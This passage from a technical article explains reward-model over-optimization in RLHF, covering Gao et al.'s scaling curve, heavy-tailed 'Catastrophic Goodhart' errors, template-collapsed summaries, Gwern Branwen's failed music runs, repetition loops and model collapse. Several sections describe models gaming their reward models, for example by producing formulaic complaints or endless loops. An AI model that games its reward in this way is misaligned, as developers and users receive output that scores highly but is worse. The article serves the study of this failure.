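The first prediction follows from the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, without any power-seeking. If two routes to a wedding earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the base model's proportions. Suppose the base model inserts a section break one time in 1,000 and then opens the new story with a wedding one time in 500. The route through a break then has a probability of 1 in 500,000 after any story. After a scene between two lovers, a direct route is far more likely. After a battle in space, a direct route might have a probability of only 1 in 10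 million, and the tuned model would use the break about 95% of the time. Further training would not change that share unless the break earned a higher reward, for example by getting away from a gloomy scene sooner.

### How a reward model goes wrong

Over-optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A text can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it equally in either case. The harder training pushes for a high score, the more the result depends on the reward model's largest errors.

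Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate several ways in which this can happen. In the mildest, the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, the expected quality of a text with score s is

s × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If quality has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 0.5, a text that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. That is lower than its score, but higher than the 1.33 expected of a text that scores 2. Noise of this kind wastes part of the training but never makes the text worse.

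Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the language model moves away from familiar text. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the labeled examples, the reward model may keep raising the score for length long after the extra words stop helping. The language model can exploit an error like this after nearly every prompt, since any answer can be made longer and any story can end at a wedding.

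### Many posts, one complaint

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes samples from an over-optimized summarization model, whereas no samples survive from the wedding model. The researchers trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, using different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers' ratings fell further below what the reward model predicted, until its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The paper plots these ratings against KL divergence, and the samples come from a model that had reached 250 nats.

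Summaries had a limit of 48 tokens, so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token. This model typically assigned the tokens it wrote about 180 times the probability that the model it started from did.

The posts' subjects included a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, a colleague who watched Netflix all day and a landlord who would not repair a fridge. Most of the printed summaries contain an accusation of stubbornness "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" or something close to it. They also contain a complaint about "negatively effecting" some part of life, the invented word "thoghtwise", and a plea for help in changing "this dumbass shitty ass policy". Each one still conveys roughly what its post was about. The model had collapsed onto a template and filled a few slots in it from the post.

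This fits Christiano's explanation of the weddings. A summary about the wrong subject would presumably have scored badly, so the subject kept varying. The complaint, which could follow any post, hardly varied.

The researchers' tests of their later reward models suggest where the plea for help came from. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. People did ask for advice in many other posts in the dataset, so good summaries often ended with a question. The reward model had apparently learned to reward such questions even where they didn't belong.

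The version with 6.7 billion parameters made this mistake only about 26% of the time. But it did worse than the smaller model on another test, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice in 58% of cases, compared with 85%. None of these tests used the early reward model behind the strange summaries, so the connection remains a plausible guess.

Another possible sign of over-optimization is that the 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only 62% when the summaries came from the model trained on feedback. But agreement between labelers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the summaries may simply have become harder to tell apart.

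These failures don't require a learned reward either. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used their reward models to choose.

### A curve for the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimization with human labelers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

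true reward = d ( α − β′ log d ), where d = √KL(π, ρ)

The constants α and β′ depend on the reward model, and β′ is unrelated to the penalty strength β. The base model's true reward is zero by definition. The slope of the curve is α − β′ − β′ log d, so the peak is at

d = exp( α/β′ − 1 )

and the true reward there is β′d. The gain has vanished completely when d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that of the peak.

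Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in graphs, so the table uses invented values, with α at 1 and β′ at 0.4.

| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 nats | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 nats | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 nats | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 150 nats | 12.2 | −0.03 |
| 250 nats | 15.8 | −1.65 |

The peak is broad, so stopping at 5 or 50 nats instead of 20 loses less than 0.3. But its position is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering β′ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves it from 20 nats to 41. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β′ and almost the same α, so a model could be trained further against them before reaching the peak. A larger tuned model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

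The formula was fitted to data and has no theory behind it. It must be wrong very close to the base model, where it implies an infinite slope. The researchers ran nearly all of this training without a KL penalty. When they did use one, it didn't improve quality at a given distance from the base model, but they warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

The paper's appendix illustrates what happens to single answers with a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The researchers did no further training. They generated n answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. When n was 10, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small model and 0.48 on the gold model. When n was 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. When n was 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model rated a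 pothole above the riddle's usual answer, so it also makes errors, and they can't be found in an experiment that treats its scores as the truth.

In theory, fresh labels should help. If researchers split the same total distance into k equal parts and train a new reward model for each, the formula gains the term β′d log k. In the table's example, splitting the 150-nat run in two would add 3.4 to the true reward. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the constants stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up, but they did not test it. The 2019 online sentiment runs, with 19 updates to the reward model, showed no advantage over offline training. Perhaps their target of 10 nats was too short a distance for new labels to matter.

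The curve also measures only average quality, so a model that ended every story at a well-written wedding could be at its peak. Labelers disliked the over-optimized summaries when judging them individually. Nobody has reported whether the wedding stories were also bad individually or only tiresome as a set.

### When a few scores are far too high

The curve falls slowly at first, so a KL limit somewhere near the peak would prevent most of the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

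Suppose the chance that a text from the base model scores above t is 1/t². About one text in a million then scores above 1,000. If a tuned model writes such a text one time in 200 and otherwise writes exactly like the base model, its average reward rises by about 5 points or more, with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by less than 0.3. Under the original assumption, a model that occasionally writes texts scoring above a million can gain the same 5 points with a divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. If the enormous scores are all errors, the text is no better than before.

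A KL penalty hardly discourages this, because the model barely changes. Kwa and colleagues suspect that holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would also fail under heavy-tailed errors. But the outcome would not resemble the wedding parties, because 199 out of 200 texts in the example would be as varied as before. A reward model can therefore be badly exploited without any visible collapse.

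Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like a bell curve, though the larger model's results for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the scores are only an indirect guide to the errors.

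Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that weakening the penalty should make the optimal model better and better if true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But in Gao's experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The most likely reason is that real errors aren't independent of the kind of text, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Even a moderate error in favor of weddings or pleas for help can ruin the output, because the model can produce that kind of text every time.

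### Tests since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curve on methods that adjust a language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Over-optimization can therefore happen without a separate reward model. A correction for answer length failed to prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

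A newer revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. Their reasoning starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and, in their simplified model, reveal nothing about any others. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M texts is expected to be no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. That gives a ceiling of 4.3 for 5,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so sixty times as much labeling raises it by about a fifth.

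They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, against 57% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. For the larger reward models, √log M had a clearer advantage.

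The rule also suggests how far to train, because the KL limit should grow with log M. Log M is 8.5 for 5,000 comparisons and 11 for 60,000. The sentiment task had 5,000 labels and a KL target of 10 nats, which is of the same order. This may be a coincidence, since each label was a choice among four texts and the rule omits a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

Aouad and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, which limited them to a distance of about 9 nats from it. Their results support the claim that quality rises slowly with more labels and more distance, but don't cover the distance at which the summaries turned into pleas for help. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

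## What happened when an outsider ran the same code on music?

OpenAI published its training code in September 2019. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had trained GPT-2 to write poems and folk tunes, soon began adapting it. His report, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, covers about 23 rounds of training and rating between November 2019 and January 2020, which did not improve the music. It includes his settings, scripts and some of the tunes from the failed runs.

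He started with poetry but gave up after a few rounds. Most of the poems were free verse, which he had to judge by meaning, and each went wrong in its own way. He doubted that a reward model could learn such faults from simple comparisons. Folk tunes seemed easier, because their most obvious fault was repetition. He used ABC notation, a text format in which a few lines give a tune's number, title, metre and key, and letters after them stand for the notes.

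The base model was the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on such tunes. In each round, Branwen trained a reward model on the ratings collected so far, ran PPO against it, and then compared new tunes in pairs, listening to about ten seconds of each. He recorded 7,429 ratings by hand, which took more than 40 hours. The number of pairs he compared is slightly lower, because he recorded each tie as two ratings, one win for each tune. A script added automatic ratings, bringing the total to 25,508.

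His two graphics cards had far less memory than the eight OpenAI used, and whole tunes are much longer than 24-token continuations, so he changed many settings.

| Setting | OpenAI's public code | Branwen's music runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 64 tokens from a book | The same 2 tokens every time |
| Length of output | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Episodes per batch | 512 | 18 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
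| Starting value of β | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| KL target | 6 nats | 25 nats |
| Human choice | Best of 4 | Better of 2 |

### How the runs ended

Every run collapsed unless it crashed or Branwen stopped it. Early runs collapsed within about 3,000 steps, and later ones lasted up to 9,000. The entropy of the output fell, and the tunes turned into loops. Most of the thirteen failed tunes in the report repeat one or two notes. "CreamPot", for example, repeats the note C bar after bar. A few others repeat a short phrase. The titles still varied, although four begin with "Molly". Branwen writes that a run typically ended up producing only one of these repetitive tunes.

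Every episode began with the same two tokens, the "X:" that opens a tune in ABC notation. In OpenAI's writing tasks, the prompts were different excerpts, which encouraged different outputs. With music, variety could come only from sampling, so if the model settled on one response to its prompt, all its output was the same.

For a final test, Branwen stopped a run at 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected it to collapse, and compared its tunes with the base model's without knowing which was which. He preferred the tuned model in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%, though he reports 46%). If the models were equally good, a result at least this low would occur about 6% of the time, so the test doesn't show that training made the music worse. It does rule out a preference rate near the 86% and 88% that OpenAI's models achieved on the writing tasks. The two sets of tunes also came from slightly different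 sampling methods, which makes a small difference even harder to interpret.

### A full stop that no tune contained

The worst bug Branwen found was a rule in OpenAI's code that gives −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place. He hadn't known the rule was there, and he noticed no problem while working on poems, which usually contain periods. Most tunes in ABC notation have none, so every tune scored −1, regardless of the reward model's output. The 2019 paper mentions the rule, but he had overlooked its implications until he reread the paper to find out why the music reward model seemed so inaccurate.

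PPO can't learn from a constant reward. Once the network predicts −1 for every tune, the advantage is always zero, so good and bad tunes have the same effect on training. Only the KL penalty still distinguishes between them, and it pushes the model back toward the base model, where training started.

In practice, the model would still change during such a run. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the code rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the only differences left are estimation errors of about 0.01, rescaling makes them about 100 times larger. The model would then receive updates of normal size that are unrelated to the quality of the music.

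Branwen removed the rule, but the runs kept collapsing until January, so it can't have been the main cause.

### Less repetition, then nothing else

Branwen wrote in his summary that training seemed to reduce repetition, yet the failed runs produced almost nothing but repetition. Both can be true because they describe different stages of a run. The base model sometimes fell into loops by itself. Branwen's ratings counted against these loops, and his script automatically failed any tune containing one of well over a hundred repetitive patterns. The reward model was therefore trained on many examples of common loops, and moderate feedback training could have made those loops rarer. Longer training could then have led GPT-2 to loops that the ratings didn't cover and the reward model overrated, as happens in over-optimization.

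His attempts to correct the reward model fit this explanation. After a collapse, he rated the resulting tunes as bad and trained again. In the comments under *on learning to summarize*, a forum post about OpenAI's 2020 follow-up, he recalls that the next run would produce tunes that were only slightly different. The loops became more complex over the rounds, but each run took a day or more and usually yielded just one new kind of bad tune to rate.

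However, the evidence that repetition decreased is weak, because it is only Branwen's impression and he gives no measurements. Repetitive text compresses well, so he considered having the script fail any tune that a compression program could shrink too much, but he never got around to it. The same check could have measured repetition before and after training.

### What the reward model had to learn from

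Branwen had expected a reward model to detect exact repetition easily. After seeing the failed tunes, he wrote in a script comment that the small GPT-2 reward model apparently couldn't. The model's size may have been part of the problem, but his data format may also have hidden the repetition.

The code required every rated tune to be exactly 256 tokens long, so he padded the shorter ones with less-than signs. OpenAI's code uses a special padding token that the network ignores, but the less-than sign is an ordinary character. The winning tune in his published example ends in 68 of them, and the losing one in 132. The reward model took its score from the last token, so it often scored a tune, good or bad, right after a long run of one repeated character. That probably made it harder to learn that such runs are a fault. During PPO, the model always wrote 256 tokens without this padding, so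 the reward model was scoring texts unlike those it had learned from.

A reward model's score can vary greatly with the token at which it is read. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a summarization study by Hugging Face and its collaborators, reports scores for one summary of −7.04 at a token in the middle and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker. Branwen doesn't mention padding as a possible cause, and only retraining with properly hidden padding could show how much it contributed.

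He suspected the automatic ratings, which made up 71% of the total and mostly recorded whether a tune was valid ABC notation that a program could turn into sound. The reward model may therefore have learned mainly to detect notation errors and learned little about what he liked.

The script also had a fault that the report doesn't mention. If both tunes in a pair failed the checks, Branwen meant to record a tie. But if the first tune fails, the script immediately declares the second the winner, so it never reaches the instruction for ties. Because the order of the tunes was random, the error added noise without favouring any kind of tune. The noise could have been considerable. If 46% of the tunes were broken and the pairing was random, 71% of pairs would contain at least one broken tune, and both would be broken in three out of ten of those pairs.

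In hindsight, Branwen thought the root cause was that the reward model hadn't learned enough, and he would first have changed how he paired the samples. OpenAI's labelers chose between continuations of the same excerpt, so their preference had to be due to the continuation. Branwen compared unrelated tunes, which could differ in key, metre, rhythm and melody, so he couldn't tell from a single choice which difference mattered. He likens shared openings to using identical twins in an experiment. The argument is reasonable, but he also wanted the model to write whole tunes, including the opening, and ratings of tunes with shared openings would have been less useful for that.

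Branwen may have had too few ratings. In the mock sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues used the same size of GPT-2 as Branwen and a perfectly consistent simulated labeler, but they still needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices before training on a learned reward worked nearly as well as training on the classifier itself. Branwen had 7,429 ratings for a much subtler judgment. OpenAI's human sentiment task needed only 5,000 choices, but it used a model six times as large. Branwen also later concluded that larger models learn more from each rating. He was less convinced that better labels would have helped, since he was the best possible judge of his own taste.

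### A small batch and a slow penalty

A poor reward model explains why the music didn't improve, but how the runs collapsed also depended on the training settings. With 18 episodes in a batch instead of 512, the average that guides each update is about five times as noisy. A 9,000-step run made more than four times as many updates as one of OpenAI's main writing runs, using less than a tenth as many episodes. Branwen's lower learning rate partly offset this by making each update smaller.

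The learning rate was also supposed to fall to zero by the end of training. With batches of 18, the million episodes in his settings would have taken about 55,600 steps. If the rate fell evenly, it was still at 84% of its starting value after 9,000 steps. His runs therefore collapsed while the learning rate was still high, whereas OpenAI's rate dropped as its runs neared their end.

Another of his edits may have accidentally affected training. To get better samples from finished models, he changed the defaults in the code's sampling file so that it chose only from the 40 most likely tokens. Hugging Face's reconstruction cites the same file for sampling during training, where OpenAI drew from the whole vocabulary. If the new default applied there too, PPO was training on samples that didn't match the probabilities it was adjusting. When Hugging Face informally tested a similar mismatch by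 leaving the temperature out of the probability calculation, KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

Measured per token, Branwen's KL target was stricter than OpenAI's, so his weaker KL penalty is a less obvious cause of the narrowing than it looks. He reduced the penalty coefficient β because the original value seemed to keep the model from exploring, and he sometimes let the KL divergence rise on purpose to collect bad tunes for rating. But KL divergence adds up over tokens, and his outputs were more than ten times as long as OpenAI's. OpenAI's target of 6 nats over 24 tokens allows 0.25 nats per token, while his target of 25 nats over 256 tokens allows only 0.10.

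A tune can loop and still stay well under a total of 25 nats. A language model tends to give a note a high probability once it has repeated many times. If the base model gives each of 250 repeats a probability of 95%, a model that always writes them adds only 12.8 nats. That falls below 6 nats if the probability is at least 97.6%, which is possible in a long loop. So even OpenAI's target might not have ruled out such tunes.

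Branwen then went back to a stronger penalty, closer to OpenAI's settings. Under the weak penalty, runs had broken down gradually, in what he calls a double bounce. Now training stayed stable for a long time and then suddenly collapsed.

The program that adjusts β may explain the change. In OpenAI's code, as Hugging Face presents it, the largest adjustment per step is

0.2 × n / 10,000

where n appears to be the number of episodes in a batch. For a batch of 1,024 this is about 2%, as in the paper. For a batch of 18 it is 0.036%, so doubling β takes about 1,900 steps instead of 35. If the KL divergence stayed well below the target for 3,000 steps, β would lose about two thirds of its value, and the program couldn't raise it again in time once the model started to collapse. PPO's original adaptive penalty, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* mentions as a forerunner, could double β in a single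 adjustment. This is only a hypothesis, but a log of β from the run would be enough to test it.

### The method or the set-up?

Branwen blamed the method as well as his own choices. PPO treats the reward model as a black box and needs only one high-scoring text, so he thought it wasted a lot of computing on finding a single flaw. He proposed dropping the tuned model and using the reward model's gradients to edit many texts at once, which would at least expose several flaws per run. He acknowledged that the resulting sequences might no longer correspond to sensible text.

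Hugging Face's reconstruction suggests that the set-up mattered more. With OpenAI's settings, its learning curves nearly matched the original code's on the sentiment and description tasks, using GPT-2 models as small as Branwen's, so a small model and PPO are not enough to cause a collapse.

In the reconstruction, a small difference in implementation also disturbed the training. The machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow both include Adam, the routine that sets the size of each update, but they apply one small constant in it differently. Switching from TensorFlow's version to PyTorch's made the estimated KL divergence about six times as large after the first two passes. The switch affected performance only slightly for the smallest GPT-2 but more for GPT-2 XL, and in one sentiment run the KL divergence reached 17.5 nats, against a target of 6. Branwen used OpenAI's TensorFlow code,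 so this difference can't explain his results.

Hugging Face had less success with summarization. Its researchers ran OpenAI's original code on suitable hardware and saw the reward rise, but they could not readily reproduce the copying that the 2019 paper describes. They called the training brittle and thought the model had overfitted. A single run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, so they didn't pursue it. They also had to replace some of OpenAI's data that was corrupted or missing, which may have contributed to the failure.

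Other researchers had trouble with the method too. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) trained GPT-2 to meet requirements such as including a certain word. Plain REINFORCE, without a KL penalty, produced texts made up of a few repeated tokens. Ziegler and colleagues' method usually avoided that, but its samples lacked variety in 5 of 17 experiments. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) also reports a loss of variety and "very unstable training" with that method. Both papers argue for an alternative, so their authors may have put less effort into tuning the older method. Still, the reports make it unlikely that Branwen caused all of his difficulties himself.

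The best evidence that the method can work outside OpenAI is a 2024 study in which Hugging Face and its collaborators reproduced the company's 2020 summarization results. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size, and included the failures in their analysis. Larger models gave better summaries, and the two larger sizes outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The researchers list more than 20 implementation details. One is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes the probabilities used in PPO and the KL penalty unreliable. They had 92,858 comparisons, about twelve times as many as Branwen rated by hand, and started from models that had already learned from human-written summaries.

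*on learning to summarize* raises the question of whether OpenAI had found the right approach or just had the resources to keep trying until something worked. Even the original batch size was hard for Branwen to run on his hardware. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the results of many small batches before each update, would have let his cards match the effect of a batch of 512, but OpenAI's code didn't support it. At the speed he recorded, a full run of a million episodes would have taken nearly nine days, and 23 rounds would have taken more than six months.

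## Can a model collapse without any reward?

Most of the failed tunes from Branwen's music runs repeated one or two notes, but GPT-2 can also loop without any feedback training if the program always picks the most likely next token. A model can also lose variety by training on its own text, because rare phrases drop out by chance. And if people keep only the samples they like and train a model to imitate them, its output can narrow as much as under reinforcement learning, even though the program never calculates a reward.

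### Loops in ordinary GPT-2

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* measured how often the 774M version of GPT-2 gets stuck repeating a phrase. The researchers generated 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table also gives perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when text is predictable.

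| How the program chose tokens | Texts stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 at T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 at T = 1 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Sampling from all tokens at T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling from all tokens at T = 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
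| Human-written text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

A perplexity of 1.5 means that a typical token had a probability of about 67%, compared with 8% for human text. People rarely write the most predictable word many times in a row. The paper conjectures that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a better model of human text would not by itself stop the loops.

The same network loops in three texts out of four or in almost none, depending on how a program uses its probabilities. Branwen's failed tunes looped far more than the web texts did under random sampling. But folk tunes repeat themselves more than web pages do, so the right comparison would have been with tunes from his own base model at the same settings.

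Loops persist because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in a model with 750 million parameters, about the size of the 774M GPT-2 but trained only on Wikipedia articles. They fed it the same sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token at each repetition. More than 90% of the tokens were more likely in the second occurrence than in the first, even in "sentences" of randomly chosen tokens. The probabilities kept rising, then levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were already likely before any repetition, which are the kind produced by always picking the most likely token.

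Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence, and the probability of each token has reached 0.9. Random sampling then reproduces the whole sentence only 35% of the time, so the loop soon breaks. At 0.99, it reproduces the sentence 90% of the time. A program that always picks the most likely token never leaves the loop in either case. Feedback training usually concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, which makes random sampling behave more like always picking the top one. Feedback training could therefore produce loops even if repetition earned no extra reward.

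Training can also reduce the tendency to repeat. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that trained it to make each repeat less likely than the one before. Repetition fell sharply, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

Current explanations focus on parts of the network that copy. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes evidence that certain neurons amplify this signal, with those in the middle layers detecting a repeated pattern and those in the top layers driving the copying. However, *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares loops that follow natural text with loops triggered by a repetitive prompt, and concludes that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

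Researchers also disagree about how much of this comes from the training text. In a 2023 experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on collections of text sorted by how repetitive they were, and found that more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes that result and adds a comparison of 17 existing models. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, he repeatedly took the most likely next token, using only the last two tokens as context. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended on a token that then repeated forever, against 5% in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same text, so the text alone did not determine the outcome. But two tokens are an unusually short context, and in four of six models the effect vanished when the context was extended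 to 16, so we can learn little from the comparison about loops in ordinary writing.

### How phrases disappear by chance

In the simplest loop without judgments, a model generates text, a new model learns from that text alone, and the process repeats. Suppose that every new model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly. A phrase with a frequency of 0.001 is missing from 1,000 independent draws with a probability of

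0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an output is missing from the sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never come back. The risk of losing it builds up over the rounds and depends on how many copies the sample would contain on average.

| Expected copies at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost within 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | about 84% |
| 3 | 5% | about 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 18% |

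The phrase's average frequency over many such experiments stays at 0.001, because the phrase disappears in most of them but becomes more common in a few. A model trained by reinforcement learning with equal rewards drifts in the same way.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) shows that this idealised process must eventually end with a single output. Each output's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency, so the phrase in the example would take over in one experiment out of 1,000. Drift therefore differs from collapse under a reward, where GPT-2's gibberish won because a classifier scored it highly.

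Collapse without a reward is also slow. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the time until only one output remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the initial entropy. If each round used 1,000 samples, two equally common styles would coexist for about a thousand rounds. For web-scale text, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse.

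A real language model doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. It gives every token some probability, so it can rebuild a lost phrase from words that remain. It also makes errors, which the next model learns.

### Experiments with generated text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a model from Meta about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token block of that text with 64 tokens of its own, and trained the next model on the continuations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches, while the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

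The experiment doesn't isolate chance losses, because the models wrote their text with beam search, which systematically leaves out unusual phrases and is prone to loops even without retraining. Shumailov and colleagues tried to rule out repetition as the cause by penalizing it. The penalty reduced repeats but roughly doubled perplexity, and later models degraded at least as much, which is some evidence that repetition was not the whole problem. But a strong penalty also forces a model into odd wording, which then becomes training text for the next model.

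The later models became narrower in that more of their text was highly probable under the first model, but they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. The invented jackrabbits, for example, are an error as well as a loss of variety.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of repeatedly training models on generated text. They used a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12 to 125 million, starting from a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, a model generated as much text as the original collection contained, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch. When they replaced the old text with the new, the error in predicting real stories rose from round to round. When they added the new text to everything collected so far, the error stayed level or fell. This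 held for every model they tried. The replacement runs worsened faster with sampling at T = 0.3 than at T = 1.

Part of the advantage could have come from having more text. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues enlarged the replacement data to the same size, without including the original stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

A calculation for linear models explains the difference. Let c be the first model's expected error, and let n be the number of rounds. The expected errors are

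replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10c if each round's data replaces the last and 1.55c if the data accumulates, where c is the squared error after one round. When data accumulates, text from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise adds c/i² to the squared error. The total therefore never exceeds (π²/6)c, or about 1.64c, however many rounds follow.

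A model with low error can still stop producing rare kinds of output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models that generate pictures of faces. When trained on accumulated data, these models still varied major features such as gender, but they seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, repeated the loop with the standard 124M GPT-2 and no human text. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, and Liu fine-tuned it on them. By the end, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" were 126% more frequent. Question marks had fallen by 92%, exclamation marks by 99% and passive constructions by 56%. The number of different words per 100-word passage rose by about 10%, so someone measuring only vocabulary would have thought the text was becoming richer.

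The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1. That is a large loss of variety, but the model was still far from writing a single string, since a perplexity of 13.1 is equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens on average.

Chance alone probably didn't cause the decline, because Liu sampled at T = 0.9 and only from the more likely tokens. If each model imitated its training text perfectly, ten rounds at that temperature would have the same effect as sampling once at a temperature of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A model imitates much less exactly after one pass over a small set of texts, so the actual effect was milder. But a sampling setting that looks harmless when used once can have a severe effect when each new model trains on the previous model's output.

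Liu attributes the pattern to grammar, predicting that a construction should disappear faster the more nested dependencies it needs. The correlation is clear across five models, but for GPT-2 alone it could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and exclamation marks, which need no grammar, declined the most. Liu's explanation is that they were too rare at the start to benefit from the loop. A control run on human text didn't show the pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning in general is not responsible.

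*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) restarts each round from the same base model instead of the latest one, and passes only the generated text from round to round. Liu cites it as evidence that vocabulary becomes less varied, but variety increased in his own GPT-2 run. Restarting may contribute to the difference, or the two projects may have measured different aspects of vocabulary.

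### How far the danger applies in practice

Researchers call the deterioration of models trained on generated text "model collapse", but they disagree about how to define it. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare kinds of data. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

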